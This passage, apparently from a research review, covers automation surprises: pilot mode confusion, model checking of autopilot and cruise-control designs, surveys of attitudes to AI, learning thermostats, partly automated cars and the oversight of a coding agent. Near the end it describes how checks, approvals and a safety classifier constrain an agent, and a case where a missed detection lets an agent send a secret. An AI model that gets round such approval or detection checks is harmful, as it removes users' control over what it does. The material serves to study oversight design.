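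Some of the pilots in the simulator had been unaware of gaps in their knowledge. One said after the flight, "I never knew that I did not know this". Sarter and Woods thought that the pilots, especially the experienced ones, had more trouble than one would expect from the earlier survey answers. They suggested that pilots overestimate their understanding because they can rely on a few familiar methods, rarely meet situations that would expose a gap, and get little feedback when they do.

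Those pilots differ from the users Shneiderman had in mind, who feel unable to control a system. They probably felt in control on most flights, and rightly so. They had less control in a few rare situations, but they could not feel anxious about this because they had never thought about those situations. Surveys are therefore an uncertain guide to how well pilots understand the automation, since people can report only the gaps in their understanding that they have noticed.

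### Three conditions for surprise

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on this work and on other incidents to describe when automation surprises are most likely. They named three conditions:

1. The system acts without an immediate instruction from its user.
2. The user's mental model of how it works has gaps.
3. The system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

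The autothrottle during an aborted take-off meets at least the first two. It moves the levers forward after the pilot has pulled them back, and many pilots do not know that it will. The display labels the autothrottle's mode, but only five of the 20 pilots could name both labels that matter during the take-off run, so this feedback was evidently of limited use to them.

Shneiderman's example of an accountant whose menu rearranges itself overnight meets all three conditions if the program does not explain the change. The accountant, however, can see at once that the menu has moved. According to Woods and Sarter, pilots usually discover a surprise from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, for instance when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started to descend. By then they may have little time to correct the problem.

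Woods and Sarter identified the three conditions by comparing cases. They did not run an experiment that removed one condition at a time, so it is unclear how much a designer would gain by addressing only one. Better training should fill some of the gaps in pilots' mental models, but airlines were under pressure to shorten training. One training manager said that "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off".

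Woods and Sarter thought better feedback was the most promising remedy. They wanted displays that show what the automation will do next and let pilots notice things they are not looking for. The moving map already did this for the horizontal route, but the cockpits they studied had no equally good display of the vertical route. They also warned against adding an alarm for each problem. A voice that announces every adjustment soon becomes a nuisance, and a warning that sounds only when the automation reaches its limit may leave the crew too little time to take over.

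Woods and Sarter paraphrased pilots' questions about the automation, including "What is it doing now?" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" The second question is about control as well as understanding, and Shneiderman expected users of agents to ask questions like it.

### How designers explained the problem

Woods and Sarter also recorded how designers responded to evidence of miscommunication between crews and automation. Some said the system had "performed as designed", and some blamed "erratic" human behaviour. Others said the system was logical to them and that some people did not understand it because they were too old, too afraid of computers or too set in their ways. Some thought that whole organisations or countries "have trouble with modern technology".

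Other designers said they had given the customer what it asked for, or had wanted to do more but had to keep down costs, meet deadlines or stay compatible with an earlier aircraft. Woods and Sarter accepted that some of these pressures were real. They also thought that blaming accidents on "designer error" instead of "pilot error" would be no improvement.

The pilot's complaint is that she could not tell what the approach mode would do. The mode may well be doing exactly what its engineers intended when it ignores a second press of its button, but saying that it "performed as designed" does not address her complaint.

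The remarks are fairly direct evidence for one part of Shneiderman's observation, that designers misjudge how users will react. At least some designers treated the user's confusion as a defect in the user. But the remarks are paraphrases, and Woods and Sarter do not say how many designers made each one. Designers may also be more defensive when confronted with a failure than when they are designing. A study of how designers predict users' reactions before a product is finished would be better evidence.

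The impression of life may come from the user, since nothing in the remarks suggests that these designers thought they were making something lifelike. Woods and Sarter quote a joking definition of an agent as a program so obscure that its user must think of it as "a quirky, but powerful, person". On this view, a machine can seem alive because nobody can work out what it is doing, even if its designers gave it no face or personality.

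### Where pilots look

Pilots who discover surprises from the aircraft's behaviour may not be looking at the labels that show the mode. Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tested this in a study published in 2007. They tracked the eye movements of twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flying a one-hour scenario in a full simulator.

The pilots looked at basic flight information much more than at indications of what the automation was set to do. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes the system made by itself. At other times they looked at the mode label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

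The pilots had reason to watch speed and altitude more than the mode label. Speed and altitude matter in every mode, and the label nearly always shows what pilots expect, so they rarely learn anything by checking it. But speed and altitude reveal a mode change only after it has begun to affect the flight.

Eye tracking can't measure mode awareness by itself. In *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, Mumaw and Billman point out that a person may look at an indication without taking it in, or know something without having looked directly at it. The 2007 study is more convincing than eye movements alone because it also recorded what the pilots did and tested their mental models.

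### How often surprises happen

Researchers can stage several difficult events in an hour of simulator time, so simulator studies give little indication of how often pilots meet one at work. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) uses a survey in which 200 Dutch airline pilots answered questions about the last time they had thought something like "What is it doing now?" In an earlier report on the same survey, *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts estimated that each pilot had about three surprises a year. The typical pilot in the survey made 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise every 110 flights.

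In 90% of the surprises, the aircraft did not end up in an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage. The other 10% still matter, because an airline with 1,000 such pilots would have about 3,000 reports of surprise a year, of which about 300 would involve an undesired state. The number of separate events would be somewhat lower, because both pilots in a cockpit can report the same one.

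These figures fit the earlier surveys better than they might seem. A pilot who is surprised three times a year would agree that automation still surprises her, and so would one who is surprised on every flight. Wiener's 55% therefore shows that many pilots were still surprised, but not how often.

The Dutch pilots were volunteers too, and De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that this may have distorted the estimate of how often surprises happen. Pilots may also forget a surprise that lasted a few seconds, and they cannot report a mode change they never noticed.

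Most of the pilots (59%) said that their last surprise had not changed their trust in the automation, and only 9% reported a drop in the upper half of the scale. Shneiderman had expected users to lose trust quickly in a program that sometimes got things wrong. One pilot described programming a new approach and having the aircraft turn back towards the start of it. He understood why it had happened but was still surprised for a fraction of a second. A pilot who can explain a surprise straight away has little reason to trust the system less. Airline pilots also have training and years of successful flights behind them, which users of a new agent lack.

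### Pilots' explanations of their surprises

De Boer and Dekker used the survey answers to compare two theories of automation surprise. In Parasuraman and Manzey's theory, surprises result mainly from complacency and misplaced attention. In Rankin and colleagues' theory, pilots interpret events through their current understanding until something no longer fits. De Boer and Dekker argued that the survey supports the second theory, because trust seldom fell, 89% of pilots noticed the surprise themselves, and few blamed it on trusting the automation too much.

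The evidence is weaker than the study suggests. The survey asked pilots to recall a moment when they had been surprised, so they were likely to remember noticing it. Pilots may also be unwilling or unable to recognise their own complacency. Dekker had rejected complacency as a useful explanation long before this study, and a survey that relies on pilots to diagnose themselves is a weak test of his view.

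De Boer and Dekker say that pilots mentioned too much trust in only 12% of cases, compared with 19% for lack of knowledge, but these percentages may not be comparable. Pilots could give several causes for one surprise, and the 12% is 38 mentions out of all 315 causes given. Those 38 mentions equal 21% of the 180 surprises. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is a share of surprises, as the figure for malfunctions must be, pilots blamed too much trust about as often as they blamed lack of knowledge.

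Pilots attributed 63% of surprises to a system malfunction, the most common explanation. De Boer and Dekker interpret most of these answers as misunderstandings, since aircraft systems have to meet strict standards and rarely fail. That is plausible, but the survey had no equipment records to check it against. Like some of Woods and Sarter's designers, the researchers are saying that the machine probably had not failed when pilots said it had.

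### Surprise without anxiety

These studies measured what pilots knew, where they looked and whether the automation surprised them, but none reports a measure of anxiety. Landman (2017) separates surprise, a mismatch between new information and what someone expected, from startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. A slow change of course may surprise a pilot without startling her, and a loud alarm may startle her even if she knew it was coming.

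Anxiety differs from both, since it can last for an entire flight in which nothing unexpected happens. The three may still affect one another. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, propose that an automation surprise can startle a pilot and make her perform worse. Anxiety may also contribute to automation surprises. Chen (2026) lists confusion about modes among the problems that researchers have described in pilots under high workload and pressure. A study that found anxious pilots were surprised more often would therefore not show whether the anxiety or the surprises came first.

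An account by Sidney Dekker, who has flown the Boeing 737 for an airline, comes closer to the feeling Shneiderman described. In *When the airplane is more technically advanced than you*, Dekker recalls flying a small aircraft at 2,500 feet when a controller asked why he was not climbing. He could not find the right autopilot mode. He could have climbed by pulling back on the controls, as he had learned to do as a teenager, but he was "afraid" to because he thought he might lose the route he had carefully programmed before take-off and never find it again.

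Dekker had actual control throughout and knew it, but he lacked confidence that he could use it without undoing his earlier work. Good's timid computer operators had a similar fear of making an error they could not reverse. Dekker was telling a light-hearted story about himself, and one flight cannot show how common the feeling is. But it does suggest that pilots may hesitate to take over because they are worried about what they will lose, which the simulator studies could have measured but did not.

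Some unease may be useful. Barshi (2024), a NASA researcher and qualified airline pilot, writes in *In, On, and Out of the Loop* that people who supervise automation still struggle to judge when to step in. He wants designers to make systems announce what they are about to do. Until they do, he recommends "proper paranoia", which means remembering that even a very reliable machine may do something unexpected at any minute. More of this wariness might have helped the pilots who took minutes to notice the missing glideslope. These studies did not test whether anyone can stay that wary through years of uneventful flights without tiring of it or becoming anxious.

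## Formal models that find automation surprises

A simulator session can cover only a few of the situations a pilot might meet, and someone must build the simulator first. An analyst can also look for automation surprises without a simulator, by comparing a description of the machine with a description of what its user believes about it.

### Comparing the machine with the user's model

In 2002 Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a method for comparing a machine's behaviour with the user's mental model of it. The analyst describes the machine as a list of states and, for each state, the inputs or events that move it to another. She describes the user's mental model in the same way, but includes only what the user could learn from the display and the instructions. She then runs the two models together on the same inputs and searches for any pair of states that some sequence of inputs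 can reach and in which the user's prediction differs from the machine's behaviour.

The two descriptions don't have to be identical, because a user can ignore much of what happens inside a machine and still always be right about what it will do for her. The analyst therefore has to decide which differences matter.

The search can reveal that the user is wrong about the mode. It can also reveal that she cannot predict a response, either because her model has no rule for it or because two states that look the same to her respond differently. Finally, it can reveal that she expects an option that does not exist, as in an example from *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997). A universal remote control operates a television, a stereo, a video recorder and a cable box. Someone watching a tape gets a phone call and presses "mute", but nothing happens because the remote is in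 video recorder mode, where "mute" has no function. The buttons look the same in every mode, so she has to remember which mode she last selected.

### The cruise control on the exit ramp

Andre and Degani's main example is an incident that happened to Degani. He was driving in slow traffic on a rainy night and set his cruise control to 40 miles an hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal, drove at about 60 for some ten miles, and forgot about the cruise control. He took his foot off the pedal on a downhill exit ramp, expecting the car to slow down for the curve at the end. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over again. The jolt surprised him and he lost control of the car as it sped into an empty intersection.

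The incident met all three of Woods and Sarter's conditions for surprise. It also suggests that a driver can feel calm just before a surprise, since Degani presumably felt in control until the jolt.

The table simplifies Andre and Degani's chart of the system. Switching the system off leads to state 1 from any state, and the table leaves out what happens if the driver presses "set" a second time.

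| State | Who controls the speed | What changes the state | What the controls show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Off | Driver | "On" leads to 2 | Off |
| 2. On, no speed stored | Driver | "Set" leads to 5 | On |
| 3. On, speed stored | Driver | "Resume" leads to 5 | On |
| 4. Engaged, driver overriding | Driver | Slowing to the stored speed leads to 5; brake leads to 3 | On |
| 5. Engaged and active | Cruise control | Gas pedal leads to 4; brake leads to 3 | On |

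Andre and Degani used an earlier notation and did not run the two-machine search, but the search is easy to run on their chart. A driver might believe that the cruise control takes over when she presses "set" or "resume", and that pressing either pedal gives her control of the speed until she presses one of those buttons again.

She turns the system on (state 2), presses "set" at 40 (state 5), and then presses the gas pedal (state 4), and each time she is right about who controls the speed. When she releases the pedal, the machine moves to state 5 and the car slows to 40. Her model has no rule for this event, so she still thinks she controls the speed. The search has found a response she cannot predict, which leaves her wrong about the mode. It also finds a missing option, because she expects "resume" to work in state 2, when there is no stored speed.

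Teaching her the missing rule would not be enough. As Andre and Degani point out, even a driver who knows the whole chart cannot predict what will happen if she has forgotten what she did earlier. When her foot is on the gas pedal and the switch is at "on", the system could be in state 2, 3 or 4. If she releases the pedal, the car will return to cruise control from state 4 but keep slowing from states 2 and 3.

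Andre and Degani recommended clear feedback about the mode. A light that comes on only in states 4 and 5 would let a driver who knows the rule predict what the car will do at 40, but not whether "resume" will work. A display of the stored speed could let her predict both if it were blank in state 2, dim in state 3 and bright in states 4 and 5.

Another fix is to remove the automatic transition. If the gas pedal cancelled the cruise control as the brake does, the system would go from state 5 to state 3, state 4 would disappear, and the car would never take over without the driver pressing a button. But she would have to press "resume" every time she sped up to overtake. The designers could make the pedal cancel the cruise control only after a minute of overriding, but this would add a hidden timer, and she could not tell whether 50 seconds or 70 had passed.

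### The climb that did not stop at 5,000 feet

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, ran this kind of search by computer on a case from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour simulator missions.

The autopilot of the MD-88 airliner has a "pitch mode", which determines how the aircraft climbs, for instance at a fixed vertical speed or at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant. The pilot can also arm "altitude capture", which stops the climb at a selected altitude. When the aircraft gets close to that altitude, the autopilot switches by itself to a pitch mode that levels the aircraft smoothly, and disarms capture at the same time. If the pilot then selects another way of climbing, the aircraft stops levelling and nothing limits its climb.

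In the NASA simulator, a controller cleared a crew to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain selected 5,000, which armed capture, and began climbing at about 2,000 feet a minute. At 4,000 feet he pressed a button to hold the airspeed instead. Three seconds later, the autopilot switched to the levelling mode. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to climb at about 4,000 feet a minute, which cancelled the levelling. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He levelled off at about 5,500 feet with an altitude warning sounding.

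Capture had armed and then disarmed itself. The only sign that the aircraft would no longer stop at 5,000 feet was that the label "ALT" had vanished from one window of the display. Like the pilots who lost the glideslope signal, the captain had to notice that something was missing. Nobody could have read the display in the tenth of a second before he turned the wheel. But at 4,000 feet a minute, the aircraft would have taken about 13 seconds to cover the remaining 900 feet or so, so a conspicuous warning might still have helped him.

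### How the search found it

Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, its pitch mode (one of four) and whether capture was armed. He imagined a pilot who believed that capture, once armed, stayed on until the aircraft reached the selected altitude or she turned it off. She didn't need to know about the levelling mode. Rushby counted her belief that capture was on as correct if capture was armed or the aircraft was levelling, since either would stop the climb.

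He then used Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), a program from Stanford University that tries the possible actions and events in different orders until it finds a disagreement or has covered every reachable state. This kind of exhaustive search is called model checking. Murφ found the following sequence in 0.24 seconds.

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Pilot thinks capture is on |
|---|---|---|---|
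| Start | Vertical speed | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling | No | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes |

In the third row, the pilot correctly expects the aircraft to level off but is mistaken about a detail, and the mistake starts to matter when she takes her next action.

Rushby already knew about this surprise, so finding it demonstrated the method but did not test whether the method can discover unknown surprises. Leveson and Palmer had identified the same problem by hand, looking for mode changes that happen without a pilot's instruction. *Model Checking Interactor Specifications* (2001) also applied model checking to this case.

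The search was more useful when Rushby tried to repair the design. Leveson and Palmer had suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude and begins to hold it, though they warned that this might have other effects. Rushby's search found that if a pilot interrupted the climb by selecting altitude hold, the repaired autopilot would disarm capture while she still believed it was armed. After he changed that rule back, the search found that a pilot who pressed the capture button again during levelling would think she had cancelled the capture, but the aircraft would continue to level off.

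Rushby solved this by making the autopilot ignore the button during levelling. Murφ then covered all seven reachable states and found no disagreement. But his new rule also stops the imagined pilot from changing her belief when she presses the button, so the result assumes she knows that the button does nothing at that moment. That may credit pilots with too much knowledge, since six of the 20 pilots in the Boeing 737 simulator study thought they could leave approach mode by pressing its button again.

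Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by letting her belief about whether capture was armed flip at random. If the autopilot had a light showing the true state, and she looked at it before every action, her belief was correct after each one. The eye-tracking study of Boeing 747 crews found that real pilots are less diligent.

### What a clean result proves

If the search covers every reachable state and finds no disagreement, then no sequence of the listed inputs can produce one in that model. Test flights cannot show this, because they cover only a small fraction of the possible sequences. But Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu write in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* that the proof applies to "an appropriately scaled model of a system". Rushby said he had no idea whether his rules matched the real MD-88 autopilot.

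An exhaustive search of this kind needs a finite and fairly small number of states. An aircraft's altitude can take countless values, so Rushby recorded only whether it was near the selected altitude or had reached it. His model allowed impossible sequences, such as reaching an altitude before getting near it. This can produce false alarms, but it doesn't hide disagreements of the kind he was looking for, because the model includes everything the real aircraft can do. For problems that depend on timing or motion, analysts can add other tools. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with a simulation to look for automation surprises.

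The mental model is harder to get right because no engineering document describes it. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe's *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises* (2017) found no link between pilots' explanations and their flying experience. In one of its five cases, 89 pilots tried to explain a related problem with altitude capture. A controller changes the altitude just as the autopilot begins to capture the old one, the pilot enters the new altitude, and the aircraft keeps climbing without levelling off anywhere. Forty-four pilots gave only acceptable explanations, 37 gave no acceptable ones, and eight gave a mixture. Across the five cases, the share giving only acceptable explanations ranged from 21% to 83%. The study's summary gives 19% and 86%, but these figures appear to be numbers of pilots.

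With pilots so divided, a design that passes the search for one mental model may still surprise many of them. Rushby answered that the analyst is looking for error-prone designs, not describing a particular pilot, so testing plausible expectations is enough. The analyst can also test several models, and Rushby suggested one based on the training manual, a version of it without the rarely used parts, and one carried over from another type of aircraft. Testing several makes the method more convincing, though a pilot may still hold a belief that no analyst thought of.

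Even a correct mental model does not help a pilot who is too busy to recall it, and Rushby acknowledged that his method does not cover such problems.

### Checking the rules without guessing what drivers believe

Analysts can ask whether anyone could predict the machine before they make assumptions about the user. In *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, Byrnes and Sturton did this with the 2018 international standard for adaptive cruise control. They wrote four rules that a predictable system should obey and used a computer to list every case in which the standard allowed a violation.

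| Rule | Violations | Potentially dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The mode changes only when the driver does something | 24 | 18 |
| The same mode, inputs and conditions always lead to the same next mode | 46 | 24 |
| Hidden settings do not affect the next mode | 38 | 12 |
| In a given mode, the same driver input always leads to the same next mode | 8 | 8 |

Suppose the driver presses "cancel" just as the car in front slows down. The standard does not specify whether the system should go to standby or start following the other car. Byrnes and Sturton proposed giving system errors the highest priority, then the driver's inputs, then automatic changes. For some other problems, such as a hidden timer after which the system stops holding the car stationary, they recommended telling the driver through the display.

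Many of the 116 violations arise because the standard leaves open a choice that each manufacturer must make. Others arise because the system is meant to switch between keeping a set speed and following another car without the driver's help. The total therefore does not mean that any one car has 116 faults.

Byrnes and Sturton had to model a driver to find out which confusions could be dangerous. They simulated eight traffic situations in which the driver acted on a mistaken belief about the car's mode and corrected herself after 1.5 seconds. They called a confusion dangerous if it caused a crash from starting conditions that an unconfused driver could have handled. The cars started only 4.5 metres apart and could be travelling at up to 40 metres a second, at which speed a car covers 60 metres before the driver corrects her mistake. The 62 dangerous cases are therefore useful for deciding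 what to fix first, but not for estimating how often drivers will crash.

### Agents without a list of modes

Engineers decide what modes an autopilot or a cruise control has, so an analyst can list them. An agent built on a language model has no such list. Its next action may depend on the wording of the request, everything earlier in the conversation, and the contents of any file it has opened. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10<sup>43</sup> ten-word sequences. Most are nonsense, but the rest still far outnumber the tens of millions of states that Rushby described as routine for a search that lists them one by one.

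The number of states would matter less if the analyst could group them, as Rushby did with altitudes. This worked because the autopilot follows the same rule at every altitude that counts as near the target. An analyst can't be sure that an agent will treat two similar requests alike. The agent may even respond differently to the same request the second time, which would break Byrnes and Sturton's rule that the same conditions always lead to the same next mode.

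Analysts can still apply the method to the ordinary software around the language model, which determines what the agent may do without permission. For example, if an email program sends nothing until the user presses "approve", an analyst can treat the agent's text as an unpredictable input and prove that no message leaves without approval, whatever the agent writes. The proof fails if the agent has another way to send messages, such as running a command on the user's computer. It also does not show that the user will read each message before approving it.

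The search would work as follows for the agent in the group chat experiment that asked only about secrets. The software has three states: writing, waiting for approval and sent. It goes from writing to waiting if a detector flags the message, and straight to sent if not. A user may believe that the agent always asks before revealing a secret. The search would find a disagreement between this belief and the software in one step, where the detector misses a secret and the agent sends the message. A designer could have found that path before recruiting participants, but measuring how many people it affected required the experiment.

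## Public surveys and records of everyday use

### What Americans say about AI

In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan American research organisation, asked 3,488 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The margin of error was 1.8 percentage points.

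The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited, from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Year | All adults | Ages 18 to 29 | Ages 50 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Pew worded the question differently in 2021, so the first row is not strictly comparable with the others. Nearly all of the overall rise came between December 2022 and August 2023. The total has hardly changed since then, but concern has risen among adults under 30 and fallen by about the same amount among those aged 50 to 64.

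People can be concerned about AI in society without feeling anxious while using a product. In the same survey, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. A translator who expects this may feel calm while a chatbot drafts a letter for her, and may even worry more about her job because the draft is good. To measure the anxiety Shneiderman described, Pew would have to ask people how they felt just after using a particular program, as Good did.

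Americans are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. Of these, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one. For the effect on themselves, the figures were 31% negative and 23% positive. Of all adults surveyed, 30% said their own use of chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% said it hurt.

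The same survey found that 49% of adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew had changed that question too. The 52% who are mostly concerned and the 49% who use chatbots could in principle be almost entirely different people, so these figures don't show that many people use a technology that worries them.

### Wanting more control and accepting help

A June 2025 Pew survey of 5,023 adults gives better evidence that the same people hold both attitudes. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) found that 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, while 73% were willing to let it help at least a little with everyday activities. These shares add up to 134%, so at least 34% of adults gave both answers. By the same reasoning, at least 23% were more concerned than excited about AI and still willing to accept some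 help from it. Most of those willing to accept help wanted only a little, since 13% of all adults would let AI assist them a lot.

The share wanting more control had risen from 55% in 2024. Over the same period, the share unsure fell from 26% to 21%, while the share comfortable with their level of control fell only from 19% to 17%. The increase therefore seems to have come more from undecided people making up their minds than from satisfied people becoming dissatisfied.

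Most adults (57%) also felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. They may well be right, because a person has little say over whether a bank or an employer uses it. In Pew Research Center's *Many Americans don't think they have a say whether AI is used*, which covers healthcare, 53% felt they had little or no say and 63% wanted more. A patient who feels this way wants to be able to refuse the use of AI, or at least to be asked. An undo button would not give her that choice, though it would help someone whose own agent has made a mistake.

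### Fear of self-driving cars

AAA, an American motoring organisation, interviewed more than 1,000 drivers in January 2025 and found that 61% were afraid of riding in a self-driving car, down from 66% a year earlier, according to F&I Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). Another 13% would trust the car, and 26% were unsure, according to KQAK's *AAA*.

AAA's survey offers trust and fear as opposite answers, but a nervous flyer may trust an airline enough to board and still be afraid throughout the flight. Drivers who report fear are also predicting how they would feel in a self-driving car, since they may never have been in one. AAA did not measure how anxious anyone was during a ride.

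The share of people who say they are afraid of self-driving cars has varied considerably. It was 75% in Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016) and 78% in a survey reported by Fortune (2017). Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives 63% for 2017, presumably from another survey later that year, and more than 70% for 2019. CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* reports a later rise from 55% to 68% in one year.

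With about 1,000 drivers in a survey, chance alone would usually move a result by no more than about 3 points either way. Chance could explain much of the latest fall, from 66% to 61%, but not a jump of 13 points. Few drivers can have changed their minds because of rides they took that year. News of crashes is a more likely cause, though the surveys don't establish this.

Many people who feared fully self-driving cars still wanted some automation. In the survey that Fortune reported, 78% were afraid to ride in a self-driving car and 59% wanted autonomous technology in their next vehicle, so at least 37% gave both answers. The two answers are consistent if these people expected to be able to overrule the technology. However, some drivers misunderstand what they are buying. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that 22% of Americans expected systems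 with names like Autopilot to drive the car without any supervision.

### Living with a learning thermostat

Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had installed the Nest, a thermostat that learns from its owners. Ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks.

The Nest thermostat had two features that acted without being told to. Auto-Schedule used people's temperature adjustments to produce a weekly schedule after about seven days, and kept revising it. Auto-Away changed the temperature to save energy when a sensor had detected no movement for about two hours. Owners could edit the schedule, override the temperature from a phone and switch either feature off.

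Most owners liked the Nest overall, mainly because it was attractive and much easier to use than their old thermostat. They were less happy with its learning feature. Yang and Newman write that more than half of the participants found it remembered their settings well enough, but they list only nine who said so and eight who said it did not work well.

The Nest thermostat could record what people did but not why. One man turned the temperature down for his visiting pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, and the thermostat treated this as a new habit. He had been satisfied with it in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of removing it and said, "I feel like I've lost control over it." He had kept most of his actual control, since he could still set the temperature by hand or turn off the learning, but he had lost the ability to teach the thermostat which of his actions to ignore.

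Owners corrected the Nest thermostat's learned schedule in several ways. Six days after installing it, one owner replaced the schedule with his own. Another noticed that the thermostat had learned a week of playful adjustments, so he erased everything and then made no more than three changes a day, to suit what he thought it could learn. Months later he deleted some temporary settings and the Nest stopped learning, which he assumed was probably his fault.

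Misunderstandings could also make a correction worse than the original problem. One man was working at home when Auto-Away registered the house as empty and let it warm to about 80 degrees Fahrenheit. He turned the feature off but was not sure this would solve the problem, so he walked past the sensor once an hour for the next six hours. A week later, he found that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out. He regretted turning Auto-Away off, but didn't turn it back on because he expected the same error to recur.

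His hourly walks are the closest thing to anxious behaviour in the study. Most other reactions were annoyance or puzzlement, and one owner called the thermostat "arrogant". Yang and Newman did not measure anxiety, and a room that gets too warm poses little threat.

Only one of the 19 households had abandoned the Nest, even though many owners had to correct it. But these owners had paid $249 when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. Most were well off and keen on technology, and in 18 of the households a man was in charge of the thermostat. People who disliked the idea of a thermostat that learns would not have bought one. Yang and Newman also found that other household members often used the Nest like an ordinary thermostat, so a study of reluctant users might have started with them.

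Interviewers spoke to nine of the households again in 2013, when people had owned the thermostat for 12 to 21 months. Many owners could not remember when they had last checked the schedule. When the interviewers asked them to look, people in four households discovered that the Nest was not doing what they had believed. In one household, it had cooled the empty house over a weekend. One owner said he had faith in the thermostat because it was computerised and fancy, and lit up when he put his hand near it.

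These owners had become comfortable with a machine that was wasting their energy, which would have looked like success in a satisfaction survey or a count of how often they used the device. MIT Technology Review's *EmTech* (2014) reports that a vice president of the Nest's maker said owners touched it an average of 1.6 times a day, which she took as a sign that people like it. But such a count also includes corrections, as when an owner turns the temperature back down every evening after the machine has raised it.

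### Driving a partly automated car

Mica Endsley, who devised the three levels of situation awareness, recorded her experiences driving a Tesla Model S for six months and published her analysis in 2017. The car's Autopilot could steer within a lane and adjust its speed to traffic, but the driver had to supervise it. Endsley reported confusion about modes, unexpected interactions between them, and a tendency to become distracted. She also found that her situation awareness varied more than in ordinary driving.

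One driver's diary cannot show how common these problems are, and Tesla has since changed its software many times. Endsley is an expert on automation, so she may have noticed confusions that another driver would have missed, but she should also be less likely than most people to get confused.

Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to film 20 volunteers driving borrowed cars for about a month. Some of the cars had a system that kept them centred in the lane as well as controlling their speed. After a month with this system, drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengaging from driving, such as looking at a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

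The volunteers had not chosen to buy these cars, and Reagan and colleagues compared the same people at the beginning and the end. A tendency for relaxed people to buy automated cars therefore cannot easily explain the change. The drivers evidently became used to the system, although it needed as much supervision as on the first day.

In 2022 the institute surveyed regular users of three such systems. It found that 53% of General Motors' Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, although none of these cars could drive itself. AAA found widespread fear of driverless cars, but many owners of these partly automated cars were not worried enough.

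### How people supervise a coding agent

The makers of software agents can observe delegation on a larger scale than any road study could. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Until August 2026, it asked for permission before each action by default, but users could approve actions in advance.

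*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of Anthropic's usage records, reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. This increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause.

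Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* interprets the change as a move from checking every action to letting the agent run and stepping in when needed.

That interpretation is reasonable, but the figures do not show that experienced users supervise more closely. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, so she has little need to interrupt. Once she switches to automatic approval, interrupting is her only way to stop it. Her turns may also be longer. If they last twice as long, interrupting 9% of them means slightly fewer interruptions per hour of work than interrupting 5% of the shorter ones. The records also cannot show how often users should have interrupted but did not.

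### Approving 97% of requests

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for several types of customer. In this mode, a separate program called a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous, so users no longer have to approve every action themselves. Anthropic justified the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) with data on how people had handled approval requests.

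Users approved 97% of the proposed actions. Anthropic suggests that many were clicking by reflex, but the approval rate alone is not enough to establish this, because attentive users would also have approved 97% if that share of the actions was harmless.

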